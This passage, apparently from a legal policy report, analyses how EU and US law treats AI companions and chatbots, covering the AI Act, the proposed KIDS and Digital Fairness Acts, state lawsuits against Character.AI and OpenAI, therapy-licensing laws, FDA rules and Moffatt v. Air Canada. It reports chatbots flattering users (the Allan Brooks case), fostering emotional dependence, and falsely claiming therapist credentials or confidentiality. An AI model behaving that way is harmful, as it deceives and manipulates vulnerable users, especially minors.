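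The Act sets stricter rules for systems that infer emotions from a person's voice or face than for those that infer them from typed text. One reason is that people choose their words but cannot easily control a tremor in their voice. The Act's preamble also doubts the scientific basis of emotion recognition, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. These concerns fit a camera that watches call-centre workers, but they produce an odd result for a chatbot. The company learns much more about a student from a typed confession than from a shaky "I'm fine", yet only inferring emotion from the voice brings the stricter rules.

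A company can probably avoid the emotion recognition category without making its assistant less intimate. It could convert speech into text and have the model analyse only the text. If its voice model processes sound directly, it could instead argue that the model's purpose is to hold a conversation, not to infer emotions. The preamble gives this argument some support, because noticing that somebody is whispering or has raised her voice is not emotion recognition unless the system uses this to infer an emotion. But a company would have trouble making the argument if it advertised a voice that "knows how you feel".

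The Act bans emotion inference in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, and the guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data. In the guidelines' example, a student may use an emotion-recognising language-learning app on her own, but her school may not require her to use it. The legality of a mood-detecting voice feature in the homework assistant could likewise depend on whether a school requires it.

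### What the company must disclose

Article 50 is the part of the Act that most clearly covers chatbots. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly informed, by the time of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances.

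The maker of the student's assistant could probably rely on that exception, although a notice is so easy to add that omitting it would be unwise. The maker of a companion that claims to be a 17-year-old boy could not rely on it. One clear notice seems to be enough in either case, whereas New York requires another every three hours. Article 50 also does not require a crisis protocol or break reminders. A European user who tells a general assistant that she wants to die therefore has no specific right under the AI Act to a referral, although every American companion law that Tobey and colleagues reviewed requires one.

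Providers must also mark synthetic text, sound and images so that software can detect their origin. This helps a teacher checking whether a chatbot wrote an essay, but does little for a student who talks to one at night. A business that uses an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it. That duty already applies, although the high-risk duties for the same systems do not start for another year.

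### What the underlying model owes

The assistant runs on a general-purpose AI model, which the Act regulates separately. The model's developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce risks at European scale, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

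Those risks include harm to public health. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*, companies must therefore test how their models could affect mental health and reduce any risks they find. This is the closest the Act comes to a general duty to prevent what happened to the student. Its weakness is that much of the danger comes from what a company adds to a model, such as memory, a persona or late-night notifications. A developer could test its model thoroughly and then sell it to a start-up that used it to build a companion that plays a jealous boyfriend. The start-up would be responsible for the finished companion, but it would not take over the developer's duty to assess systemic risks unless it modified the model substantially.

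The same division affects who supervises the chatbot. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, exclusive power over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. ChatGPT and Gemini are examples. National authorities supervise most companions that start-ups build on another company's model. The AI Office has the advantage of seeing both the model and the assistant. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on an assistant the Office supervises, the Office must say within four months whether it will.

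The student can complain to an authority, but the Act gives her no right to compensation. A proven breach of the Act might help her claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive.

### The dates now in force

The Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the main disclosure duty, as the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses.

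| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation, on exploiting vulnerability, and on emotion inference at work and school | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| Telling users that they are interacting with an AI or exposed to emotion recognition | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking synthetic content | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
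| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including emotion recognition | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products and their safety components | August 2, 2028 |

### Whether companions should be high-risk

The case for listing companions as high-risk starts from a comparison with other products. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Tech Policy Press that the EU has strict rules for medical devices and even toys but lets businesses release chatbots that give psychological and medical advice. She compared their users to "human guinea pigs". High-risk status would require the provider to look for dangers before selling the system, including dangers from foreseeable misuse and any likely effects on under-18s. The provider would also have to monitor the companion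 after release and report deaths or serious injuries to the authorities. At present, a small company that builds a companion on somebody else's model may have to do little more than tell users it is an AI.

The Commission cannot add companionship to the high-risk list alone, because it may add uses only within the eight existing areas and companionship does not fit any of them. Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act.

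The wording of a new entry would matter even more than the decision to add one. If it followed the rest of the list and covered systems "intended" for companionship, it would include Replika but miss most general assistants, much like the exemption in New York's first law. Yet people confide in general assistants too. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17, in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they turned to it to confide. The figure is self-reported and comes from one country, but it suggests that an entry limited to declared companions would leave out many of the conversations that worry legislators. An entry based on foreseeable use would include them, but it would also impose high-risk duties on nearly every general assistant.

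The opposing view is that the EU already has enough law. Goutbeek (2025) reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued, in the Commission's public consultation on new consumer rules, that existing law addressed the harms in question. Their submissions were about digital services in general, but the same argument can be made about companions. The AI Act bans harmful manipulation, and data protection law, which Italy has already used against Replika, limits what a company may do with intimate disclosures. A longer risk assessment is unlikely to improve the behaviour of a company that ignores these laws.

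This argument is right about principles but too optimistic about enforcement. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* points out that many of the harms happen in private conversations, outside the intended use, and affect some users far more than others. An authority cannot easily discover them from outside. The think tank adds that studying these harms in a clinical setting may cause the chatbot to be classified as a medical device, which obstructs research that regulators need. A duty to test and report would shift some of this work to the company, which has the chat logs.

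The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does not fully close the gap either. It requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security, according to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*. But the law defines an online platform as a service that distributes its users' posts to the public, and a private conversation with an assistant does not fit that definition.

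### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

Some lawyers expected new consumer legislation to deal with chatbots. The law firm Goodwin (2025) listed chatbots' minimal obligations under the AI Act among the gaps in EU law, and Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2* raised a possible right to reach a human instead of a company's chatbot. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Fairness Act, published on November 11, 2026, appears to contain no rule written for companions, and it does not amend the AI Act's high-risk list. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) lists social media, video platforms, online shops, streaming, booking sites and games as the services the proposal would cover, but not chatbots.

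The Digital Fairness Act's general rules could still apply to chatbots and companions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing or operating an online interface in ways likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". The similar rule in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. A companion app that answered every attempt to cancel a subscription with "please don't leave me" would be an obvious target. The student's conversations are less certain to count, because a company could argue that the interface is the screen and its buttons, not the text the model writes. American courts face a similar difficulty when they try to separate a chatbot's design from its content.

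Article 12 would help her more directly. It would ban companies from using profiling to target advertisements at someone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor, and from basing targeted advertisements on sensitive data such as health information. If she told her assistant that she was skipping meals, the company could not use this to advertise diet products to her. But the proposal would not oblige the company to find out her age, so the rule on sensitive data would matter most for a minor who had not disclosed her age.

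The Commission could also add manipulative designs to a blacklist without needing a new law from Parliament. It might one day list companions that make users feel guilty for logging off. It could also impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most serious cross-border infringements. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome parts of the proposal but leave open whether it would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after they entered into force.

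### A companion category in the proposed KIDS Act

The European Commission put its rules on companions in a separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act of September 17, 2026. The *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* is best known for stopping children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social media and video platforms, but it would let children keep using chatbots. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

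The proposal would define both an "AI companion" and a "general conversational chatbot". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes the duties for any such system that minors can reach:

- The provider must avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- By default, the system may not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
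- The provider must assess risks before release and, unless it is a small business, keep monitoring them afterwards.
- A chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game may not switch itself on or appear prominently, and minors must be able to opt out easily.

Roeingh objects that the two categories have little legal significance, because the duties are the same for both, and that their boundaries are hard to predict. Having the same duties is an advantage, however. The student would be entitled to the same protection whether the company called her assistant a companion or a study aid, so the company would gain nothing from changing the label. Uncertainty about the boundary between the two categories would also matter much less than it does under the American laws, though the boundary between chatbots and other software would still need to be clear.

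The memory rule is more difficult. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day to a chatbot that has forgotten them. The safety exception is meant for such cases, but to use it the company has to decide which of the things a teenager tells the chatbot may matter later. A remark about not being hungry could be small talk or an early sign of an eating disorder. A cautious company might keep almost everything for safety, and would then have to stop the chatbot from using that information to seem like an old friend.

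Nobody yet has a settled test for emotional dependence either. A company can check for sexual content by reading single replies, but dependence may develop over months in which every reply looks harmless. Tests with simulated teenagers would reveal little about this, because a simulated user has no real friendships to withdraw from. The provider would have to follow real users over time, but the proposal exempts the smallest companies, which make some of the companion apps, from that duty.

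## Claims the seller makes: consumer protection, licensing and medical devices

Most companion laws apply based on what a chatbot can do or how it behaves, but under an older group of laws, a system's category depends mainly on what its seller tells customers. A company that advertises a chatbot as a therapist may be breaking licensing law, and one that advertises it as a treatment for depression may be selling a medical device. If the company sold the same software as a diary, it might be doing neither.

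### Deceptive and unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. Every state has a similar law against them, which its attorney general enforces. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI sets out Florida's version, which is fairly typical. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, to that consumer's detriment. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

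Florida's consumer protection law covers the supply of "any good or service" and any other "thing of value", whether by sale or otherwise. A chatbot company therefore cannot avoid the law by arguing that it provides a service rather than a product, although that argument could defeat a strict liability claim.

The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so an advertisement with a misleading headline may be deceptive even if its small print is accurate. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company had mailed people checks for a few dollars. According to small print on the back, anyone who cashed one agreed to pay every month for internet access. A federal appeals court found the mailing deceptive although the small print was true. If a company aims its advertising at children, the FTC considers how a reasonable child would understand it.

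These rules already apply to AI. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC did not have to decide whether the chatbot was a product or whether it was practising law.

Consumer law is less useful for compensating injuries. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Many state laws do let customers sue, but often only for money they lost. Florida's law excludes claims for personal injury or death. If the student lived in Florida and the homework assistant's advertising had misled her, she might recover her subscription fees under this law but nothing for her depression.

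### Replika in Washington and Rome

In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the American company that makes Replika. They alleged that Luka's marketing misrepresented scientific research, made unsupported health claims and used testimonials from people who did not exist. They also objected to the app's behavior, alleging that it sent intimate messages early in a relationship to make users attached to it and offered paid upgrades during emotional or sexual conversations.

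The allegations about marketing are easier to prove. An invented testimonial is deceptive whatever product it promotes. The upgrade offers are harder to challenge as deceptive, because the user can see the price and gets what she pays for. The FTC would more likely have to call them unfair and show that users could not reasonably have avoided the injury. That is plausible for someone the app had already made dependent on it, but it requires evidence about users, not just screenshots.

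The FTC does not have to act on complaints of this kind. In September 2025 it opened a broader inquiry into chatbots that act as companions, and ordered seven companies to provide information: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Luka was not on the list. The FTC asked how the companies earn money from users' engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, what they tell parents, and how they enforce age limits. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can be slow, and an earlier one on social media and video services took almost four years to produce a report. The choice of companies shows that the FTC considers general assistants such as ChatGPT relevant to an inquiry about companions.

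Italy acted sooner, under the European Union's data protection law. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. It was concerned that Luka presented Replika as a virtual friend that could improve emotional well-being and calm anxiety, which created particular risks for children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million, on three main grounds:

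- Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects.
- It had no system for checking ages, although it claimed to exclude minors.

The authority also found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient, and it opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model.

None of the three grounds depends on whether Replika is a companion. A budgeting app with the same faults would also have broken the law, though its users would have disclosed less. Relying on these grounds made the case easier to prove but limited what the fine could achieve. Luka could correct its privacy policy and check ages properly while leaving Replika just as likely to make lonely adults dependent on it.

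### Kentucky's case against Character Technologies

On January 8, 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders. It was the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies to demand stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional output.

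The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company behind Character.AI marketed it as harmless interactive entertainment. Law360's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit over chatbot safety* quotes the state's description of it as a "defective and unreasonably dangerous product", which is the language of strict liability. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) quotes another allegation, that the chatbot exploits children's inability to distinguish "between real and artificial 'friends.'" The state thus treats Character.AI as a product to claim that its design is defective, and as a false friend to explain why it harms children.

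Kentucky also alleges that the company did not disclose that it trained its model on children's data. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* notes that the state's data privacy act had been in force for only eight days when the state sued. This narrows the privacy claim, because the company can argue that the act does not cover what it did with the data in earlier years, an argument it cannot make about the older consumer protection act.

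The state is seeking a court order against future deceptive and unfair practices and, according to Legal Reader, at least $2,000 per violation. Character Technologies replied that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chats for Americans under 18. If it has ended them, a judge may see less need for an order protecting minors, but the change does not excuse earlier violations.

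The company's bankruptcy in October 2026 complicates the case but may not stop it. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, but a state can usually keep enforcing its consumer laws. Kentucky could still obtain an order and have a court set the penalties. It would then have to seek payment in the bankruptcy alongside other creditors. Naming the founders may help, because a company's bankruptcy does not ordinarily protect the people who ran it.

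Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicts that other states will adapt Kentucky's legal theories to their own statutes. This seems likely, since they can do so without passing new chatbot laws.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. Four of its ten claims rest on the state's consumer law. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for defective design, strict liability for failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation, and public nuisance, which covers harm to the public's health or safety.

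Florida, which is suing OpenAI, uses several labels for ChatGPT. The Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, calls it a "dangerous product". The complaint treats it as a product for the strict liability claims and as an "online service" for the children's privacy claim, because the federal privacy rules that Florida cites apply to online services. Elsewhere the complaint calls it a "tool" that only imitates human feeling, and one sentence refers to "the services of their ChatGPT product".

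Each label suits the law the state is invoking at that point, so the choice of labels is less careless than it looks. The risk to the state is also limited. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI, defending three private lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting, argues that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product. If a Florida judge agreed, the state would lose its two strict liability claims but could keep all four consumer claims.

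Florida's best deception claims concern statements that someone can check. OpenAI has told parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The state alleges that the free version does not verify ages and the parental controls work only if a family links its accounts. OpenAI can answer that "helps" is not a guarantee. The state could reply with test results, such as Common Sense Media's finding in October that the version for teenagers did not reliably direct young people in crisis to help.

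**Competence.** Altman called GPT-5 a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". OpenAI's advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and the state complains that they did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Courts usually tolerate vague boasts that no reasonable customer would take literally, and the remark about experts may be one. A post that encourages people to manage their healthcare with ChatGPT is more specific, and a mistake in healthcare can be much more serious.

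Florida argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" and of emotional language falsely represents that it has human characteristics. This argument is weak for adults, because automated phone lines have said "I didn't catch that" for decades and few callers conclude that a person is listening. It is stronger for young children, and for a chatbot that claims to miss or love the user.

The state also says that ChatGPT's sycophancy is unfair. It cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who examined the chat logs of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had made a great mathematical discovery. Adler found that the chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The state adds a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Adler's figures come from one extreme case, and the *Post*'s from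 conversations that users had chosen to share, so neither analysis shows how ChatGPT treats a typical user. A high rate of agreement is also not an injury in itself, because the right answer to many questions is yes.

To prove unfairness, Florida must also show that ChatGPT's benefits do not outweigh its harm. The state alleges that the dangers outweigh any benefit, but that will be difficult to prove because ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, most of whom presumably find it useful. A claim limited to flattery of minors, or to late-night messages that prolong a conversation, would be easier to win because those features benefit users much less.

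Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT. If a court counted 20,000 of them as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

So far the two sides have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. The defendants moved it to federal court, where Breckenridge (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, reported in July that the state wanted it back. A federal judge returned it to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. On September 28 the attorney general requested a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues.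 Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what he wants the court to do:

- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety, reliability and accuracy
- restrict its human-like manner, including first-person language, and stop it from prolonging conversations
- prevent OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards

The second request is an ordinary remedy for deception. The others go much further. An order about the words "I" and "me" would face an obvious First Amendment objection, and the request about new models is only loosely connected to what OpenAI told consumers in Florida. A judge could grant only the request about safety claims, which would change ChatGPT's advertising but not the product itself.

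### A friend in the advertising, a tool in the terms

In each of these disputes, the marketing or the chatbot's manner suggests a friend or an expert, while the company's terms and notices describe something much more modest.

| System | What the company promotes | What its terms or notices say |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | A companion who cares and is always on the user's side | Luka is not a healthcare provider, and Replika is not a medical or mental health service |
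| Character.AI | Lifelike Characters that hear, understand and remember the user | Characters are not real people, and users should treat what they say as fiction |
| ChatGPT | Expert help with work, health and family life | Output may be wrong and does not replace professional advice |

The conflict is sharpest when a chatbot contradicts the company's terms of service. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained to the FTC and state officials about "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's platform. According to the complaint, some characters promised users confidentiality even though the terms let the companies use what people typed. A user who believed the promise might disclose an affair or addiction she would otherwise have kept private.

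ChatGPT differs from the other two because its advertising mostly shows a capable assistant, not a friend. Florida's argument that ChatGPT is presented as a friend relies on the system's behaviour. Miami Herald's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman* quotes the allegation that OpenAI built it to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner". The state does not need an advertisement to make this argument, because a deceptive "practice" can include how a system presents itself in conversation.

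A company can fairly leave the details of a short slogan to longer terms, as customers expect, provided the terms don't withdraw what attracted the customer. For example, an airline can advertise a cheap fare and explain the baggage charge before payment. Florida also argues that OpenAI's terms are themselves unconscionable because users must take them or leave them and get no reasonable opportunity to learn how ChatGPT works. Most online services have terms like that, so this claim would affect far more than chatbots if it succeeded.

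### Therapy without a licence

States license doctors and therapists so that patients can trust the title and a board can discipline those who practise badly. The laws usually forbid both claiming the title and doing the work without a licence. A chatbot can easily claim the title, as one Character did when it presented itself to Sewell Setzer as a licensed therapist. It is much harder to decide when a conversation amounts to practising medicine or therapy.

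Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed the first laws on AI therapy in 2025. Tobey and colleagues say that Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont followed. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Illinois and Nevada regulate the use of AI in licensed mental health care without defining chatbots, whereas Utah has a category called "mental health chatbots".

| State | What brings a system under the law | The student's assistant | Maximum penalty |
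|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Someone provides, advertises or offers therapy to the public, including through AI, without a licensed professional conducting it | Uncertain | $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | The provider claims that the system can give professional mental health care, or specifically programs it to do so | Probably not covered | $15,000 per violation |
| Utah | The system holds conversations like those with a therapist, and its supplier says, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with mental health conditions | Arguably covered | $2,500 per violation |

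Illinois has the strictest of the three laws. A licensed therapist there may use AI for notes and appointments, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The law defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve", read literally, could cover an assistant that calms a student before an exam. But the law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, which suggests that legislators had in mind services presented as treatment. If a court agreed, it would probably find that the law does not cover the student's assistant, unless the company had advertised it for anxiety.

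Utah took the opposite approach and allows mental health chatbots under conditions. The supplier must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, may not sell users' health information, and faces limits on advertising during conversations. A supplier has a defence if it writes a detailed safety policy, files it with the state and follows it. Utah's definition is the hardest of the three to avoid by careful wording, because it depends on what a reasonable person would believe, based on the whole experience of using the system.

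Other laws target false claims to professional qualifications. California prohibits AI systems from using terms or design features that falsely imply a licensed health professional is providing the care, and lets professional licensing boards enforce the ban. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado's companion law also restricts claims to be a dietitian or an attorney. These rules are easy to apply because an official only needs to find the false claim in a conversation, but they do not cover a chatbot that gives the same advice without claiming any qualification.

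Pennsylvania is testing whether older licensing law is enough. On May 1, 2026, it sued Character Technologies for unlawful medical practice (Bloomberg Law, *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*). The company declined to discuss the case but said that its characters are user-created, fictional and "intended for entertainment and roleplaying", and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. The company has a point about fiction, since an actor who plays a surgeon is not practising medicine. But if a character asks about a user's own symptoms and recommends a treatment for them, the user is no longer just watching a story.

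Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a private lawsuit against OpenAI in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug. Planning how one patient should stop taking a drug is much closer to a doctor's work than explaining what the drug does. Because this theory does not depend on the chatbot claiming a professional title, it protects people even when a chatbot is honest about being a chatbot. But companies might respond by refusing to discuss medication at all, which would hurt people who cannot get an appointment and only need to know whether to take a pill with food.

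### Wellness product or medical device

Under US law, a medical device is a product that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body's structure or function. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore begins with the product's intended use. This means the maker's objective intent, which the agency can infer from the company's labels, advertisements and statements, and from the product's design and distribution.

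In 2016, Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it is intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA's guidance on low-risk "general wellness" products draws a similar line. An app that claims to help people relax or manage stress can usually be a wellness product, but one that claims to treat an anxiety disorder is making a medical claim. The maker of the student's assistant could advertise it as "a calm voice after a hard day" without consulting the FDA. If the maker added "clinically proven to relieve teenage depression" to the same page, it would probably be selling an unauthorised medical device.

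This test makes sense because the claim itself creates a risk. A patient who reads that an app treats depression may stop taking her medication. The test also keeps the FDA from having to approve every diary and meditation recording. The FDA authorises apps whose makers support their medical claims with evidence. In 2024 it cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app that adults with major depression use alongside antidepressants.

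The test works badly for chatbots because a company can avoid the cost of proving safety by claiming less for its product. Woebot, a chatbot that delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health by that November, when its advisers met to discuss the technology. Meanwhile, people with depression continued to confide in general assistants, whose makers did not claim that they treated any condition. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced a health feature for ChatGPT that can use people's medical records, and stated that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

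This puts the heaviest burden on the most careful companies. A developer that runs a clinical trial and wants to advertise the result needs the FDA's permission, while a competitor that runs no trial and promises only "support" may not need it. The FDA could rely more on the design part of its test. If a company built a feature that scored users' messages for depression and then led them through a standard course of therapy, the agency could reasonably infer a medical purpose whatever the advertising said. This approach would not cover the student's assistant, which has no such feature and responds to whatever she brings up.

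### Whether a disclaimer is enough

If a category depends on the seller's words, a seller can try to change the category by changing the words. Suppose the company behind the student's assistant adds a banner to every conversation: "I am a study aid. I am not a friend or a therapist." The company changes nothing else, and the assistant still remembers her troubles and asks about them at midnight.

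A disclaimer can sometimes help a seller avoid regulation, but it usually fails when the seller contradicts it elsewhere. In 2024 the FDA sent warnings to several online sellers that had labelled weight-loss drugs "for research purposes only". Their websites described the products' effects on people's weight, so the agency treated them as drugs for human use. By the same reasoning, Luka cannot easily advertise relief from anxiety and then rely on its terms to deny any connection with health. The overall-impression rule in consumer law leads to the same result.

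The student's company is in a stronger position because its advertising and its banner agree. A claim that it deceived her into expecting a friend would probably fail, and Nevada's law and the FDA's device rules probably would not apply. She could still argue that the practice was unfair, which does not require a false statement. The company would reply that the banner made the injury reasonably avoidable, since she could have closed the app. That reply is decent for an adult in the first week but much weaker for a 16-year-old who has confided in the assistant every night for months, especially if the company's data showed that users like her ignored the banner.

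The banner would help least where the law depends on the system's behaviour. The assistant would still meet California's definition of a companion chatbot, and any defect in its design would remain, although a jury might count the banner as a warning. In Utah, the banner would be one of many facts relevant to what a reasonable person would believe. It might or might not help in Illinois, where the law covers people who provide therapy as well as those who advertise it.

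Sellers can fairly argue that an honest description should count for something, because it lets parents choose and may keep away people who are looking for treatment. A law that ignored descriptions entirely could also treat ordinary kindness as unlicensed therapy. A homework assistant should be able to answer sympathetically when a student writes that she failed a test and feels worthless, without its maker needing a licence. But a description is reliable only while it matches what the company sees in its records. Once the company sees thousands of teenagers discussing self-harm with its "study aid", it knows the description is incomplete. An attorney general could then reasonably call it deceptive to keep telling parents that the assistant is only for homework.

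## Agent: who answers for what a chatbot says and does

Sellers increasingly describe their assistants as "agents", meaning that the systems can carry out tasks with little supervision. The law on human agents mostly does not cover these systems, even though they often do work that a legal agent used to do, such as booking a hotel. This affects who pays when the work goes wrong.

### What makes someone a legal agent

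The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) describes agency as a relationship that both sides agree to. The agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, under that person's control, and owes them loyalty.

Suppose the student's mother asks an adult nephew to order four notebooks on her account, for up to $50. He has actual authority to spend that much, so she must pay the shop. If he orders forty notebooks for $400, she normally has to pay only if she gave the shop reason to believe he could spend that much (apparent authority) or if she accepts the purchase afterwards. Otherwise the shop can claim its loss from the nephew, who wrongly implied he had her permission.

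Agency law also makes principals liable for some of their agents' wrongs. Besides the rule on employees' wrongs, a principal is generally liable for false statements that an agent appears authorised to make. The injured person can usually sue the agent too.

Under a comment in the *Restatement*, a computer program cannot be an agent. It is an "instrumentality" of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody expected. The comment is twenty years old and was written with much simpler programs in mind, but the main reasons for it still hold. An AI assistant may be able to negotiate a price, but it has no assets to pay damages, and a court cannot hold it to a duty of loyalty.

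### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case on a chatbot's mistakes comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after their grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested customers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare retroactively. Employees later told Moffatt the airline did not allow this, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference in fare.

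The tribunal interpreted Air Canada's argument as a claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, though many accounts say the airline called it that. According to the passage quoted by Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal said that this "in effect" made the chatbot responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It said that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

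Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a legal agent, because principals are normally responsible for what their agents tell customers. An airline could not avoid liability by showing that a call-centre worker gave the wrong advice, so the tribunal did not need to decide what a chatbot is.

The tribunal decided the case under negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a law firm, lists what Moffatt had to prove: that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that he reasonably relied on it, and that this caused him a loss. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Mondaq explains that the tribunal also thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02,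 including interest and fees.

The ruling has limited weight. It does not bind other courts, an employee represented the airline, and apparently nobody presented evidence on how the chatbot worked or who had built it. The facts were also unusually simple, since an airline's own chatbot misdescribed the airline's own fares. If a shop's bot runs on another company's model, *Moffatt* suggests that a misled customer can sue the shop, but it does not settle whether the shop can recover the money from the developer. The case still helps consumers because Moffatt won compensation for a purely financial loss, which ordinary negligence law often does not cover.

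### Mobley v. Workday

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff relies on the word "agent". Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's AI system for recommending job applicants discriminated by race, age and disability. As Law and the Workplace (2025) explains, he claims that Workday was the agent of the employers who used its software, not that it was his prospective employer. The alleged agent is thus the company, which did the work through its software.

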